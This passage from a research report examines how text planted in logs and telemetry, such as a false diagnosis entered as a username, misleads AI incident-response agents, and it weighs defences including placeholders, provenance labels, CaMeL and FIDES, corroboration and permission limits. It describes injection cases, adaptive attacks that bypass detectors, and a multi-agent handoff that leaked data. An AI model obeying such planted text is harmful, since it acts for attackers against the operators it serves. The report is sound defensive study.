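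Replacing addresses with placeholders also makes broken links harder to find. If a redesign breaks a link, the logs fill up with requests for the same address. The agent needs that address to find the link, but outsiders can put any text in an address they request. With the placeholder, the agent knows only that visitors keep requesting Url#16. A tool could restore addresses that appear in the site's own list of current and former pages, since no outsider chose those.

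Security-monitoring assistants lose the most when placeholders replace user input, because the text of a malicious request is often the main evidence of what an intruder tried to do. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to security operations, but AIOpsShield's assumption that user input is of little use probably doesn't hold there. Even in ordinary operations, a username that contains repair advice is a strong sign of an attack, and the placeholder hides it from the agent. GPT-4o often recognised override prompts as an attack, which it could hardly have done if it had seen only the placeholder User#12.

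*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system that investigates intruders caught by decoy files, argues that the attacker's text should appear in the final report, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". It proposes shortening and escaping the text and showing it to the model only inside a region marked as data. The program that links related events would instead use a salted hash, a scrambled code that serves as a placeholder for the text without revealing it. The prototype doesn't include these measures yet. Marking the text as data also has the same weakness as structured prompting, since some planted text still works.

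### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A *static* test uses attack texts written before the attacker knows the defence, whereas an *adaptive* attacker tries a text, observes the result and revises it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

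The results cover defences similar to those that researchers have tried on telemetry. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Prompt Guard, Model Armor and ProtectAI's detector each failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks. One text that the search produced got past ProtectAI's detector. It cited a company policy under which rescheduling a meeting required deleting a certain file. Much like a false diagnosis, this gave an ordinary-looking reason for a harmful step.

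He and colleagues found a smaller effect. They averaged the worst result for each defence, and on a small open model this average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, since they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much either. *RAISED* (2026) trains models to resist injection and tests them with an automated adaptive attack. The attacking program got no signal about which attempts came closer to working, so it couldn't improve. *RAISED* does not count the failed attack as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

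Static tests are therefore more informative when a defence fails than when it succeeds. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 missed every false diagnosis even though nobody had designed the text to evade them, so an attacker would not need to improve it. The low attack success rates that remained in *Poisoning the Watchtower* and in the tests by Karanjai and colleagues are less reliable, because an attacker who studied those defences might succeed considerably more often. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider normally doesn't get.

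AIOpsShield's perfect score also comes from static attacks, but rewording a payload shouldn't defeat it, because it replaces the whole value regardless of its content. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this kind of design. It tested nine defence configurations meant to keep a model from leaking a secret against an adaptive attacker. The only one that held, through 15,000 attacks, was a simple program that searched each answer for the secret. The paper explains that an attacker's wording can't change how such a program works, and that the program only has to check for a short list of known values. The paper also gives a reason to doubt input filters, which is that nobody can list every way to phrase an attack. AIOpsShield avoids that problem by listing fields to replace instead of phrases to catch.

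An adaptive attacker would therefore look for a field that isn't on the list. Nobody has published a test of this kind of attack, but Pasquini and colleagues say that a community edition of AIOpsDoom adds adaptive attack logic. A fair test would run that edition, or a crawler built by someone else, against an application that has changed since the templates were made.

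## How can each piece of telemetry carry a record of where it came from?

Software can attach a *provenance label* to each field of a log entry that records who or what could have written it. A program outside the language model can then check the labels on the data a proposed command depends on before the command runs. In tests on office tasks, such checks stopped all or nearly all attacks, but they also kept agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. No published test appears to have tried them on incident response with planted telemetry.

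### Why labels belong on fields

In SocialNet's log entry for a failed unfollow request, Pasquini and colleagues mark only the name that the visitor sent as untrusted. Labeling the whole entry trusted because SocialNet's program wrote it would mean trusting the visitor's text too, while labeling it all untrusted would mean discarding the time and the error code, which no outsider can reword.

Cloud audit logs also mix fields that the cloud provider derives, such as the identity behind a request, with fields that the client supplies, such as file names. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* separates the two, and its prototype uses only the provider's fields to group events into sessions, so an intruder can't disrupt the grouping with a crafted file name.

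The program that writes the log is the best place to attach a label, because it can identify which values came from a request. For existing software, the marker test that finds fields for placeholder replacement could supply the labels, though it would miss the same fields as it does there. A label can be "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can list every possible writer of the value.

### Authentic is not the same as true

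A digital signature can show that the login service wrote a log entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text a visitor supplied is true. If a visitor submits a false diagnosis as a username, the service will record it in the log, and the signature on that entry will still be valid.

Signatures help more when the signer is also the source of the claim. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. In telemetry, a deployment record signed by the release system would be similar. A public ingest key is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the sender had a key anyone can copy.

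The label also needs protection, because an attacker can fake it if it is just text inside the log entry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to match each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims about origin in the result's text.

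### One record, from log entry to command

Suppose a visitor to the web shop enters the familiar false diagnosis as a username, and an agent reads the resulting log entry.

| Item | Content | Who could have shaped the content | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error code | USER_NOT_FOUND | The login service | Trusted |
| Username | A sentence that blames the database version and recommends an older one | Any visitor | Untrusted |
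| Agent's summary | Logins fail with USER_NOT_FOUND because of the database version | The login service and any visitor | Untrusted |
| Proposed command | Roll the database back to the older version | The login service and any visitor | Untrusted |

The last two labels follow from the rule that derived data keeps the least trusted label among its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for combining two labels, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. The summary combines the trusted error code with the untrusted username, so its label is U, and the command inherits that label from the summary. Adding more trusted error codes wouldn't change the result. If labels list possible writers instead, the combined label contains everyone on either list.

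Costa and colleagues built this rule into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. Ordinary code checks the labels just before each tool call. One of its policies allows a call with real consequences only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The rollback fails this check no matter how persuasive the username was.

A claim labeled untrusted may still be true, and the database version might really be the problem. But the agent would have to reach that conclusion from trusted data, such as the database's own error codes and the deployment history. Trusted labels also have limits, because an attacker who does nothing but trigger events could still mislead an agent that reads only trusted fields.

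The rule is harder to apply to a language model because nobody can reliably trace which parts of its input influenced an answer. The cautious solution is to give each answer the combined label of everything the model has read. But after reading one untrusted username, the agent can't run any consequential command, even a restart unrelated to that username.

### Four designs

The simplest design shows the labels to the model and relies on its judgement. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tags and a warning gave only partial protection. The paper recommends that the model also cite the specific fields behind any verdict that an event is harmless. A program could then reject a verdict that rests only on a User-Agent string.

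Another design keeps untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this "dual LLM" pattern in 2023. A *quarantined* model with no tools reads the text, and its answers are stored in named variables. A *privileged* model, which plans and calls tools, can pass these variables along without reading their contents. Planted text can still corrupt an answer, for example by making a summary come out empty.

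CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a program that enforces the separation. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program before it sees any data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before tool calls. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new step. For example, if the user asks the agent to check a disk and restart a service when the disk is full, an instruction hidden in a username can't add a database rollback.

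FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. It shows the model the trusted fields in a record and replaces each untrusted one with a variable. In the web shop's log entry, the model would see the time and the error code but not the username. A variable is like the placeholder "User#12", but the agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden value and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. A policy can allow such an answer to influence an action because the answer can't contain an instruction.

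This exception is riskier for telemetry than for email. If the question is whether the log lists the database version as the cause of a failure, an attacker needs only a "yes" to get a rollback. Asking whether a name contains unusual characters is safer, because the answer doesn't imply a repair.

| Design | Which model reads the outsider's text | When the agent plans | What can stop a harmful command |
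| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked text | The one with the tools | As it goes | The model's judgement |
| Dual LLM | One without tools | As it goes | Keeping the text from the model with the tools |
| CaMeL | One without tools | Before it sees any data | The fixed program and a policy check |
| FIDES | One without tools, unless the agent opens the variable | As it goes | A policy check on the labels |

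CaMeL and FIDES apply *information-flow control*, which tracks how data moves through a system and restricts where it can go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the idea to work from 1976.

### Security and task costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The basic agent in this table reads all text directly. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged the benchmark had misclassified, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

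| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policy check | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with policy check | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with policy check | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, which is the paper's headline result and the difference between the last two rows. But its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. A better model reduces this loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

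The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field they had missed. A company labeling its own logs has no list of the fields attackers will target, so it could miss one.

The zero also excludes attacks that change the agent's text without changing its actions. FIDES treats a reply to the user as inconsequential, but an advisory operations agent produces only replies. A false diagnosis could therefore reach an engineer without failing any check. The engineer would benefit from the label only if the agent's report displayed it next to the claim.

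*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while maintaining comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success considerably on tasks closer to operations work. They used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

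Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution. In incident response, an agent could diagnose an outage from the previous night's logs.

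AssetOpsBench contains no attacks, so Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. It fell to 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, their extension that also protects messages between agents. On AssetOpsBench, the extension lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

Almost all the successful attacks were against older models. Without any protection, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, so CaMeL could add little for either. But these were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as general robustness. The adaptive attacks on Gemini 4 Argon support that warning. Rewording a payload doesn't change its label, so a check on labels, like placeholders, doesn't depend on how the payload is worded.

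### Does this suit incident response?

Pasquini and colleagues object that defences based on policies or expected behaviour, including CaMeL, don't easily extend to open-ended tasks with many stages, such as incident response. A distinction from Costa and colleagues helps to explain why. They call a task *data-independent* if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains, and *data-dependent* otherwise. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks. Diagnosis is data-dependent almost by definition, because each query depends on what the previous ones found. To find out why logins are failing and fix the problem, a CaMeL program would need a branch for every plausible cause before the agent had read any metrics.

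The objection is convincing against plans fixed in advance, but weaker against FIDES, which checks labels when the agent tries to act. Most of the open-ended work in an incident is reading, which a policy can leave largely unrestricted. The actions that follow are usually of a few familiar kinds, such as restarts, rollbacks and configuration changes, so a company can write policies for them.

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence supports this reply, because their agent did about as well with placeholders as without them. If that holds more widely, an agent that sees variables in place of untrusted text should also be able to complete most investigations. It could do better than theirs when the text matters. For example, if a customer's name crashes the checkout, the agent could ask the quarantined model whether the name contains unusual characters.

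The placeholder test was narrow, though, and some repairs need a value that an outsider wrote. For example, blocking a malicious request may require the exact address it used. FIDES can set different rules for different arguments, such as allowing untrusted text in a message but not in the choice of recipient. A company could similarly allow an untrusted address in a block list but require trusted evidence for the decision to block it, although an attacker might then get a legitimate page blocked. Other repairs that fail the check would have to go to a person for approval. Running AIOpsDoom against FIDES on the AIOpsLab applications would directly test how often repairs need that approval.

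### Where labels get lost

A label protects the agent only if it stays with the data. Agents often condense old notes into shorter memories, and in doing so they can keep a claim but drop the restrictions that came with its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. The same fix would suit an operations agent's notes on past incidents.

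Files can also lose their labels between sessions. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for agents that stores each label in the file's metadata, where later sessions can find it and the agent's commands can't change it. But the shell assigns one label to each server for data from the network, so everything from a company's log server would have the same label, which wouldn't distinguish error codes from usernames. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead uses records of the agent's tool calls and memory to reconstruct where data came from, including across restarts.

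Handoffs between agents can turn untrusted data into a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, one coordinated and one sent messages. Each ran CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

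The handoff from Sentry's Seer to Cursor had the same weakness. Multi-CaMeL avoids it by sending instructions and data separately and rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. *SafeFlow* (2026) also carries labels from one agent to the next, and a model can't remove a label by explaining why the data is safe.

Untrusted text can also influence an action without being copied. Suppose a program chooses a rollback if the username mentions the database and a restart if it doesn't. The visitor who entered the username determines the choice, even though the word "rollback" comes from the program. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter and multi-CaMeL both miss some dependencies of this kind. FIDES's formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data, because Costa and colleagues consider a rule against all indirect influence too restrictive to be practical.

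### When everything becomes untrusted

Careful tracking creates the opposite problem, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. Labels spread until every piece of data has all of them, and they no longer distinguish anything. The FIDES test shows the effect on useful work: the basic agent's completion rate for messaging tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0% once the policy check was on.

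Some systems never remove labels during a session. *ActPlane* (2026), which tracks an agent's processes, files and network connections, keeps every label so that no influence goes unrecorded. An agent that reads an access log early in a long incident could then carry the untrusted label into everything it does afterwards.

Summaries make this worse because one untrusted line can taint a summary of hundreds of trusted ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, tracking the source of each claim, or keeping untrusted text in variables. For the web shop, one summary could cover error codes, metrics and deployments, and another could cover what visitors wrote. A command based only on the first summary would pass the check, as long as the model that proposed it hadn't read the second.

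Variables reduce the spread of labels but slow the agent down. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes the extra running time as substantial, which matters when a website is offline. It also calls for clear rules on when a system can safely relax a label. SafeFlow has one such rule, which allows a blocked action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised. An operations team could write a similar rule for restarting a particular service, but if the rule is too broad, an attacker can use it too.

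### Support in monitoring tools

OpenTelemetry has conventions for recording what AI agents do, such as model and tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that these records don't label how trustworthy or sensitive the data is. The paper compared them with its own format, which includes those labels, in 240 simulated agent runs, half of which had a deliberate fault. Checks on the OpenTelemetry records found 23.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the normal runs, while checks on the new format found 98.3% of the faults and flagged no normal runs.

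The comparison is biased towards the new format, because the same researchers designed both the format and the faults, and the format records approvals and other details that OpenTelemetry's leaves out. Even so, without information about where data came from, the share of faults that the researchers could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The records averaged 524 bytes each and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce.

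*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a similar log entry for each tool call, which labels the inputs and outputs and records where the outputs went next. Both formats describe what an agent did with data, but the agent would also need labels on the telemetry it reads. There is no sign that OpenTelemetry's ordinary log format or any major monitoring product provides trust labels on individual fields, though nobody seems to have surveyed the products. AWS asks customers to connect only sources with trusted data, but this applies to whole sources rather than individual fields.

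A company could already add its own labels, because an OpenTelemetry attribute is just a name and a value. For example, it could record "username_source: visitor" next to each username. But without a shared convention, another vendor's agent would probably treat that label as ordinary text.

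## When does a second signal count as confirmation?

A second signal confirms a claim only when it would probably look different if the claim were false, and only when whoever produced the first signal could not also have produced the second. Checking a claim against such evidence is called *corroboration*.

Suppose the web shop's log contains the planted username with its claim that the database version is causing login errors, and many logins are in fact failing. These errors don't confirm the claim, because they fail both parts of the test. The same errors would appear if the database were fine and someone were sending junk to the login page, and that person could be the visitor who wrote the username.

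Evidence can also pass only one part of the test. Only operators write the deployment history, but a record of no recent releases looks the same whether or not an old bug is to blame. An error code that appears only when the database crashes would be good evidence of a crash, unless an outsider can use a public ingest key to write that code into a log.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the database version causes 5% of login outages like this one, so the odds that it is the cause are 1 to 19. A signal that is ten times as likely to appear when the version is at fault as when it isn't multiplies those odds by ten, giving 10 to 19, or a probability of 34%. A second signal of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 19, or 84%.

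The second multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If one attacker produces both signals whether or not the version is at fault, the signals are equally likely in both cases, so each multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 5%.

An agent usually doesn't know whether there is an attacker. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has planted every signal the agent sees. If no one has, each signal appears 50% of the time when the version is at fault and 5% of the time when it isn't. The table shows the probability that the version is at fault.

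| Matching signals | No attacker | 1% chance that one attacker planted them all | Attacker certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 27% | 5% |

When two signals match, even a 1% chance of an attacker lowers the probability that the claim is true from 84% to 52%. Further matching signals make the claim less likely, because four genuine signals would all appear only about 6% of the time even if the claim were true, whereas the attacker always makes them match. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but perfect agreement among records that one outsider could have written is a reason for suspicion. Straiker's planted health alert, for instance, contained three invented signals that supported each other.

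### Checks that an outsider doesn't control

To test the claim about the database, the agent needs sources with different writers.

| Check | Who determines the result | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment history | Operators and their tools | A recent upgrade as the cause, if there was none | An old bug that new traffic has exposed |
| Installed version, read from the machine | The machine | A claim about a version the shop doesn't run | A false claim that names the right version |
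| The vendor's advisories (notices about known bugs) | The vendor | A claim that the vendor has announced this bug, if it hasn't | A bug nobody has reported yet |
| A fresh probe, such as logging in with a test account | The system, in response to the agent | A complete failure of logins, if the probe succeeds | A fault that affects only some customers |
| A reversible trial on one machine | The system, after a change that operators control | The version as the main cause, if the errors continue | A benefit from the restart rather than the older version |

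An agent can check the installed version in seconds, and in the trials by Pasquini and colleagues this would have exposed the supposed downgrades that were really upgrades. A matching version number is much weaker evidence that a claim is true than a mismatch is that it's false, because outsiders can often learn the version from a port scan.

The deployment history can point to causes that don't appear in any error message. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on incident reports, describes a failure of file uploads caused by a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A model working from the report instead blamed an unspecified backend service, API or database. But a release just before the errors is only modest evidence that the release caused them, since an attacker who notices it can time the errors to follow.

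An agent should look up advisories on the vendor's own site, not through a link in the log. But attackers can also read advisories and write an explanation that matches a real bug. The advisory would then confirm that the bug exists, not that it is causing this outage.

A probe gives the agent evidence that nobody wrote in advance, but the probe can fail, as HolmesGPT's check of the checkout service did. In the same tests by Dalal and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex averaged between 1.5 and 3.5 failed tool calls per run because of mistyped commands, missing programs and wrong paths. One precaution is to run the same probe against a service known to work. If it fails there too, the probe is probably faulty.

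### Trying the fix on one machine

A reversible trial is often the most informative check, because the agent changes one thing and sees what happens. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent handling a slow service after a routine deployment. It looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish the possible causes, and proposes a fix. The fix goes first to a small part of the system, with rules that undo it automatically if things get worse.

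Suppose the planted text says the current version of the shop's login service is causing login failures. The service runs on ten identical machines, each handling 600 logins in ten minutes, and 60 of those logins fail on each machine. The operators roll one machine back to the older version. If its failures drop to 5 while the others stay near 60, the version probably matters. If it still has 55 failures, the difference is within normal variation and the version is probably not the main cause.

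Installing the older version also restarts the service, and a restart alone fixes some faults. The operators should therefore restart another machine without changing its version and compare the two machines.

An attacker could spoil the trial by sending fewer bad requests to the machine with the older version. This is difficult if the shop assigns requests to machines at random and doesn't reveal which machine answered.

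Some fixes are unsafe to try even on one machine. A package from an attacker's source can run hostile code as soon as it is installed, and removing it doesn't recover any passwords the code has stolen. A database downgrade may be hard to reverse if the newer version has changed the format of the stored data. Trials are best suited to versions and settings that the operators have used before and can restore quickly. Even then, an older version may have a security hole that the trial would reopen on one machine for ten minutes.

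The agents in SREGym got similar information by checking whether the failure continued after each fix, but a trial on one machine puts fewer customers at risk.

### Evidence from several kinds of telemetry

When nobody is attacking, agents that compare several kinds of telemetry tend to diagnose faults better. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenRCA, a benchmark with 335 cases from three company systems. Ordinary code searched the metrics, traces and logs for anomalies and condensed them into short "evidence cards", which a language model then used to find the cause. This method solved 43.9% of cases with one model and 40.6% with another, while earlier methods using the same models solved at most 15.2%.

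Much of that improvement may come from condensing the data rather than comparing sources. Removing one source at a time is a better test. Without traces, the success rate fell by 45.1 percentage points on a telecom system, but by only 3.7 points on a bank's system and 0.7 on an online market. In the telecom system, a machine's own metrics often showed no sign that it was failing, and the only evidence was slow responses from the software running on it.

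In one telecom case, the model used comparisons to separate a cause from a coincidence. Two databases had brief spikes in connections shortly after 04:01, but service to customers didn't suffer until 04:19, so the model ruled out the spikes as too early. From 04:19, one container had an unusually high processor load, while another container on the same machine was normal. A fault in the whole machine would have affected both, so the model correctly identified the container as the cause.

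Adding another type of data can make a diagnosis less accurate. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with older open models. Withholding metrics typically made the models 7 to 15 percentage points less accurate at locating the fault, and withholding logs made them worse at naming its type. But withholding traces often improved the results, because the models relied too heavily on which service called which and missed other connections. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) also got its best score from logs and metrics without traces. *EviRCA* may have benefited from traces because its code had already condensed them.

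*TrioXpert* (2025), another system for diagnosing incidents, performed worse without its text sources and also without its numeric ones. This suggests that the sources contain different information, but not that the information comes from different parties. A single failed login can create a log entry, raise an error count and appear in a trace. An agent that finds these three in agreement still has evidence from only one visitor.

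### Maps of cause and effect

A dependency graph records which parts of a system rely on which others, so an agent can check whether a suspected fault could have produced the symptoms. *EviRCA* uses a simple map of which containers run on which machines. Removing the step that groups symptoms using this map lowered its success rate on the telecom system by 37.3 points. An outsider who can only send requests can't edit such a map, so it is a useful check on a planted explanation.

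Causely sells a more elaborate version, which keeps a live graph of a system's parts and the probability that each fault causes each symptom. In the company's own benchmark, Dalal and colleagues report that access to this graph raised the accuracy of root cause diagnosis from 75% to 100%. That is 9 correct answers out of 12 versus all 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's summary presents these as results from a system with a fault, but the table also includes questions about the healthy system, and at least one of the three wrong answers was a false alarm on those questions.

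The benchmark had one injected fault, a coding error in the payment service, and no attacker. Causely's formula multiplies the probabilities of the observed symptoms, which assumes they are independent once the cause is known. That assumption fails if one outsider causes several symptoms at once. The graph might still rule out a planted explanation that doesn't fit the system's structure, but it could also attribute errors that an attacker created to a technical cause.

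### Rival explanations

An agent can also look for evidence against its leading explanation. Riddell and colleagues found that settling on one explanation too early, or keeping a claim after evidence had contradicted it, was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers. This is a correlation, and difficult cases may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers.

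*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this problem for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Fault reports sometimes include the reporter's theory of the cause. The system removes the theory from the shared description and gives it to a single AI analyst, which must look for evidence for and against it. Other analysts investigate separately with different methods. Every explanation must list evidence against it or state that the analyst found none.

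On 12 past incidents, the system's top three explanations included the right code file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model. The system cost $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94. The two-case difference could be due to chance, and two human experts disagreed about the quality of the system's explanations: one accepted at least one of the top three in 9 cases, the other in 4.

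Two of the incidents are better evidence for separating the reporter's theory than the totals are. In one, the reporter blamed a truck's speed control. The single agent followed that theory in all three of its explanations and missed the fault, which an analyst that hadn't seen the theory found. In the other, only the analyst that had the reporter's theory found the right cause. An operations agent could likewise treat an explanation found in a log as a theory to test separately.

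Seegers and colleagues also count agreement between analysts as corroboration, which is risky when outsiders can write to the evidence. The analysts use the same model and start from the same summary of the recording, so a planted sentence that got into the summary would reach all of them. Their agreement would then push the attacker's explanation up the ranking. The rule can also penalise a correct answer, as in the speed-control case, where the right explanation came third because only one analyst had found it.

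Running a new test is safer than counting how many signals agree. *SoK* (2025), a review of security agents, describes a tool that generates several possible causes for a software flaw and discards those that fail validation, which substantially improved its precision.

### Citing the evidence

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (July 2026) describes an agent that may state only what it can trace to a recorded field. An investigation begins when someone accesses a decoy, which is a storage folder of fake but tempting files, such as a database backup. No legitimate work uses the folder, so access to it is much stronger evidence of an intruder than an ordinary alert.

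The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions, and the researchers found no untraceable claims in its reports. In the tenth, the intruder waited 20 minutes between listing the files and opening one, and the agent treated the two steps as separate incidents. Limiting how far back an agent looks can therefore keep it from connecting related evidence.

The researchers designed the intrusions and graded the reports themselves. They didn't run the agent without the citation rule, so it is unclear whether the rule prevented any invented claims.

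*PocketAgents* (2026) proposes that a security agent's report must name something present in the telemetry. This rule can stop the agent from inventing evidence, but the paper acknowledges that a crafted log line could still lead the agent to a wrong conclusion. The planted username is in the log, so an agent can cite it accurately and still be misled. The rule would be more useful if it also required the agent to cite at least one field that the suspected writer couldn't control. Provenance labels could identify such fields.

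### No test under attack

No published study appears to test whether cross-checking protects an operations agent from planted telemetry. The studies of diagnosis above had no attacker. *Poisoning the Watchtower* and *LogJack* included attacks, but the defences they tested were filters, prompts and restrictions on answers.

The closest evidence comes from trials by Pasquini and colleagues, in which agents could read metrics and traces as well as logs. The agents still usually recommended the attacker's fix, and some used the other sources to support the false explanation. Access to a second source clearly isn't enough. The agent also has to look for a result that would count against the explanation, and nobody has measured how much that would help.

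### Why a second model adds little

A second language model that checks the diagnosis using the same logs has no new information about the system. It can catch a mistake in the first model's reasoning, but only if it doesn't make the same one.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability that both accept a given false claim is *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%.

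Gorbett and colleagues measured that correlation between models of the same family, in tests on 15 open models that judged factual statements. Between models from different families it was 0.26, which would lower the shared errors in the example only to 3.3%. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. When simple classifiers read each model's judgement from its internal activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

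Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and estimated that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so the figures may not carry over to operations. Even so, the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, did better together than any one of them, although they were worth only about 2.6 votes.

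*EviRCA* tested two models on operations data, and both failed in 81% to 87% of the cases where at least one failed. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed in only about a third of those cases on the bank's system. Some of the overlap arose because both models read the same evidence cards, and neither could find a cause that wasn't on them.

If the evidence contained planted text, both models would read it. A more resistant model might still detect the attack, since models in *LogJack* differed greatly in how often they copied planted commands. Detecting it would be a good reason to reject the text, but wouldn't tell the operators why logins are failing. The second model would be more useful if it received different evidence, such as metrics and deployment records without any visitor's text, and made its own diagnosis before seeing the first model's.

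### Checking while the site is down

Checking takes time, and each minute of an outage may cost sales, but reading more sources needn't take long. *EviRCA* averaged between 32 seconds and about three minutes per case, depending on the system, compared with around ten minutes for an older agent that searched the raw data. The decoy agent reportedly took four to five minutes, but this is uncertain because the paper gives its waiting period as 15 minutes in one place and three in another.

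A trial takes longer, so whether to run one depends on how likely the fix is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong fix would do. Suppose a trial takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p* and a wrong fix would do as much harm as *W* extra minutes of downtime, the trial is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*W* is more than 10.

At 84%, the trial is worth running only if a wrong fix would waste more than about an hour, but at 34% the threshold is a quarter of an hour. If undoing a bad rollback takes half an hour, the operators should run the trial at 34% and skip it at 84%. If a fix could give an attacker control of the servers, the harm might equal weeks of downtime, and 84% would be far too low to skip checking. A trial would be the wrong check, though, because installing the package on even one machine could do the damage.

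The quick checks should come first because they may make the trial unnecessary. If the planted text blames a database version that the shop doesn't run, the agent can reject the explanation in seconds.

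## What should an agent be allowed to do on evidence it cannot verify?

An agent that can't verify its evidence should be allowed to read telemetry, propose fixes, and make a few small changes that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Changes that could give an outsider lasting control, such as adding a package source, should require a person's approval and evidence that the outsider couldn't have written. Software outside the language model has to enforce these limits because prompt instructions aren't enough. In *LogJack*, Llama 3.3 70B still copied planted commands in 30% of trials when the prompt told it not to execute fixes.

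### Why limits work on a deceived agent

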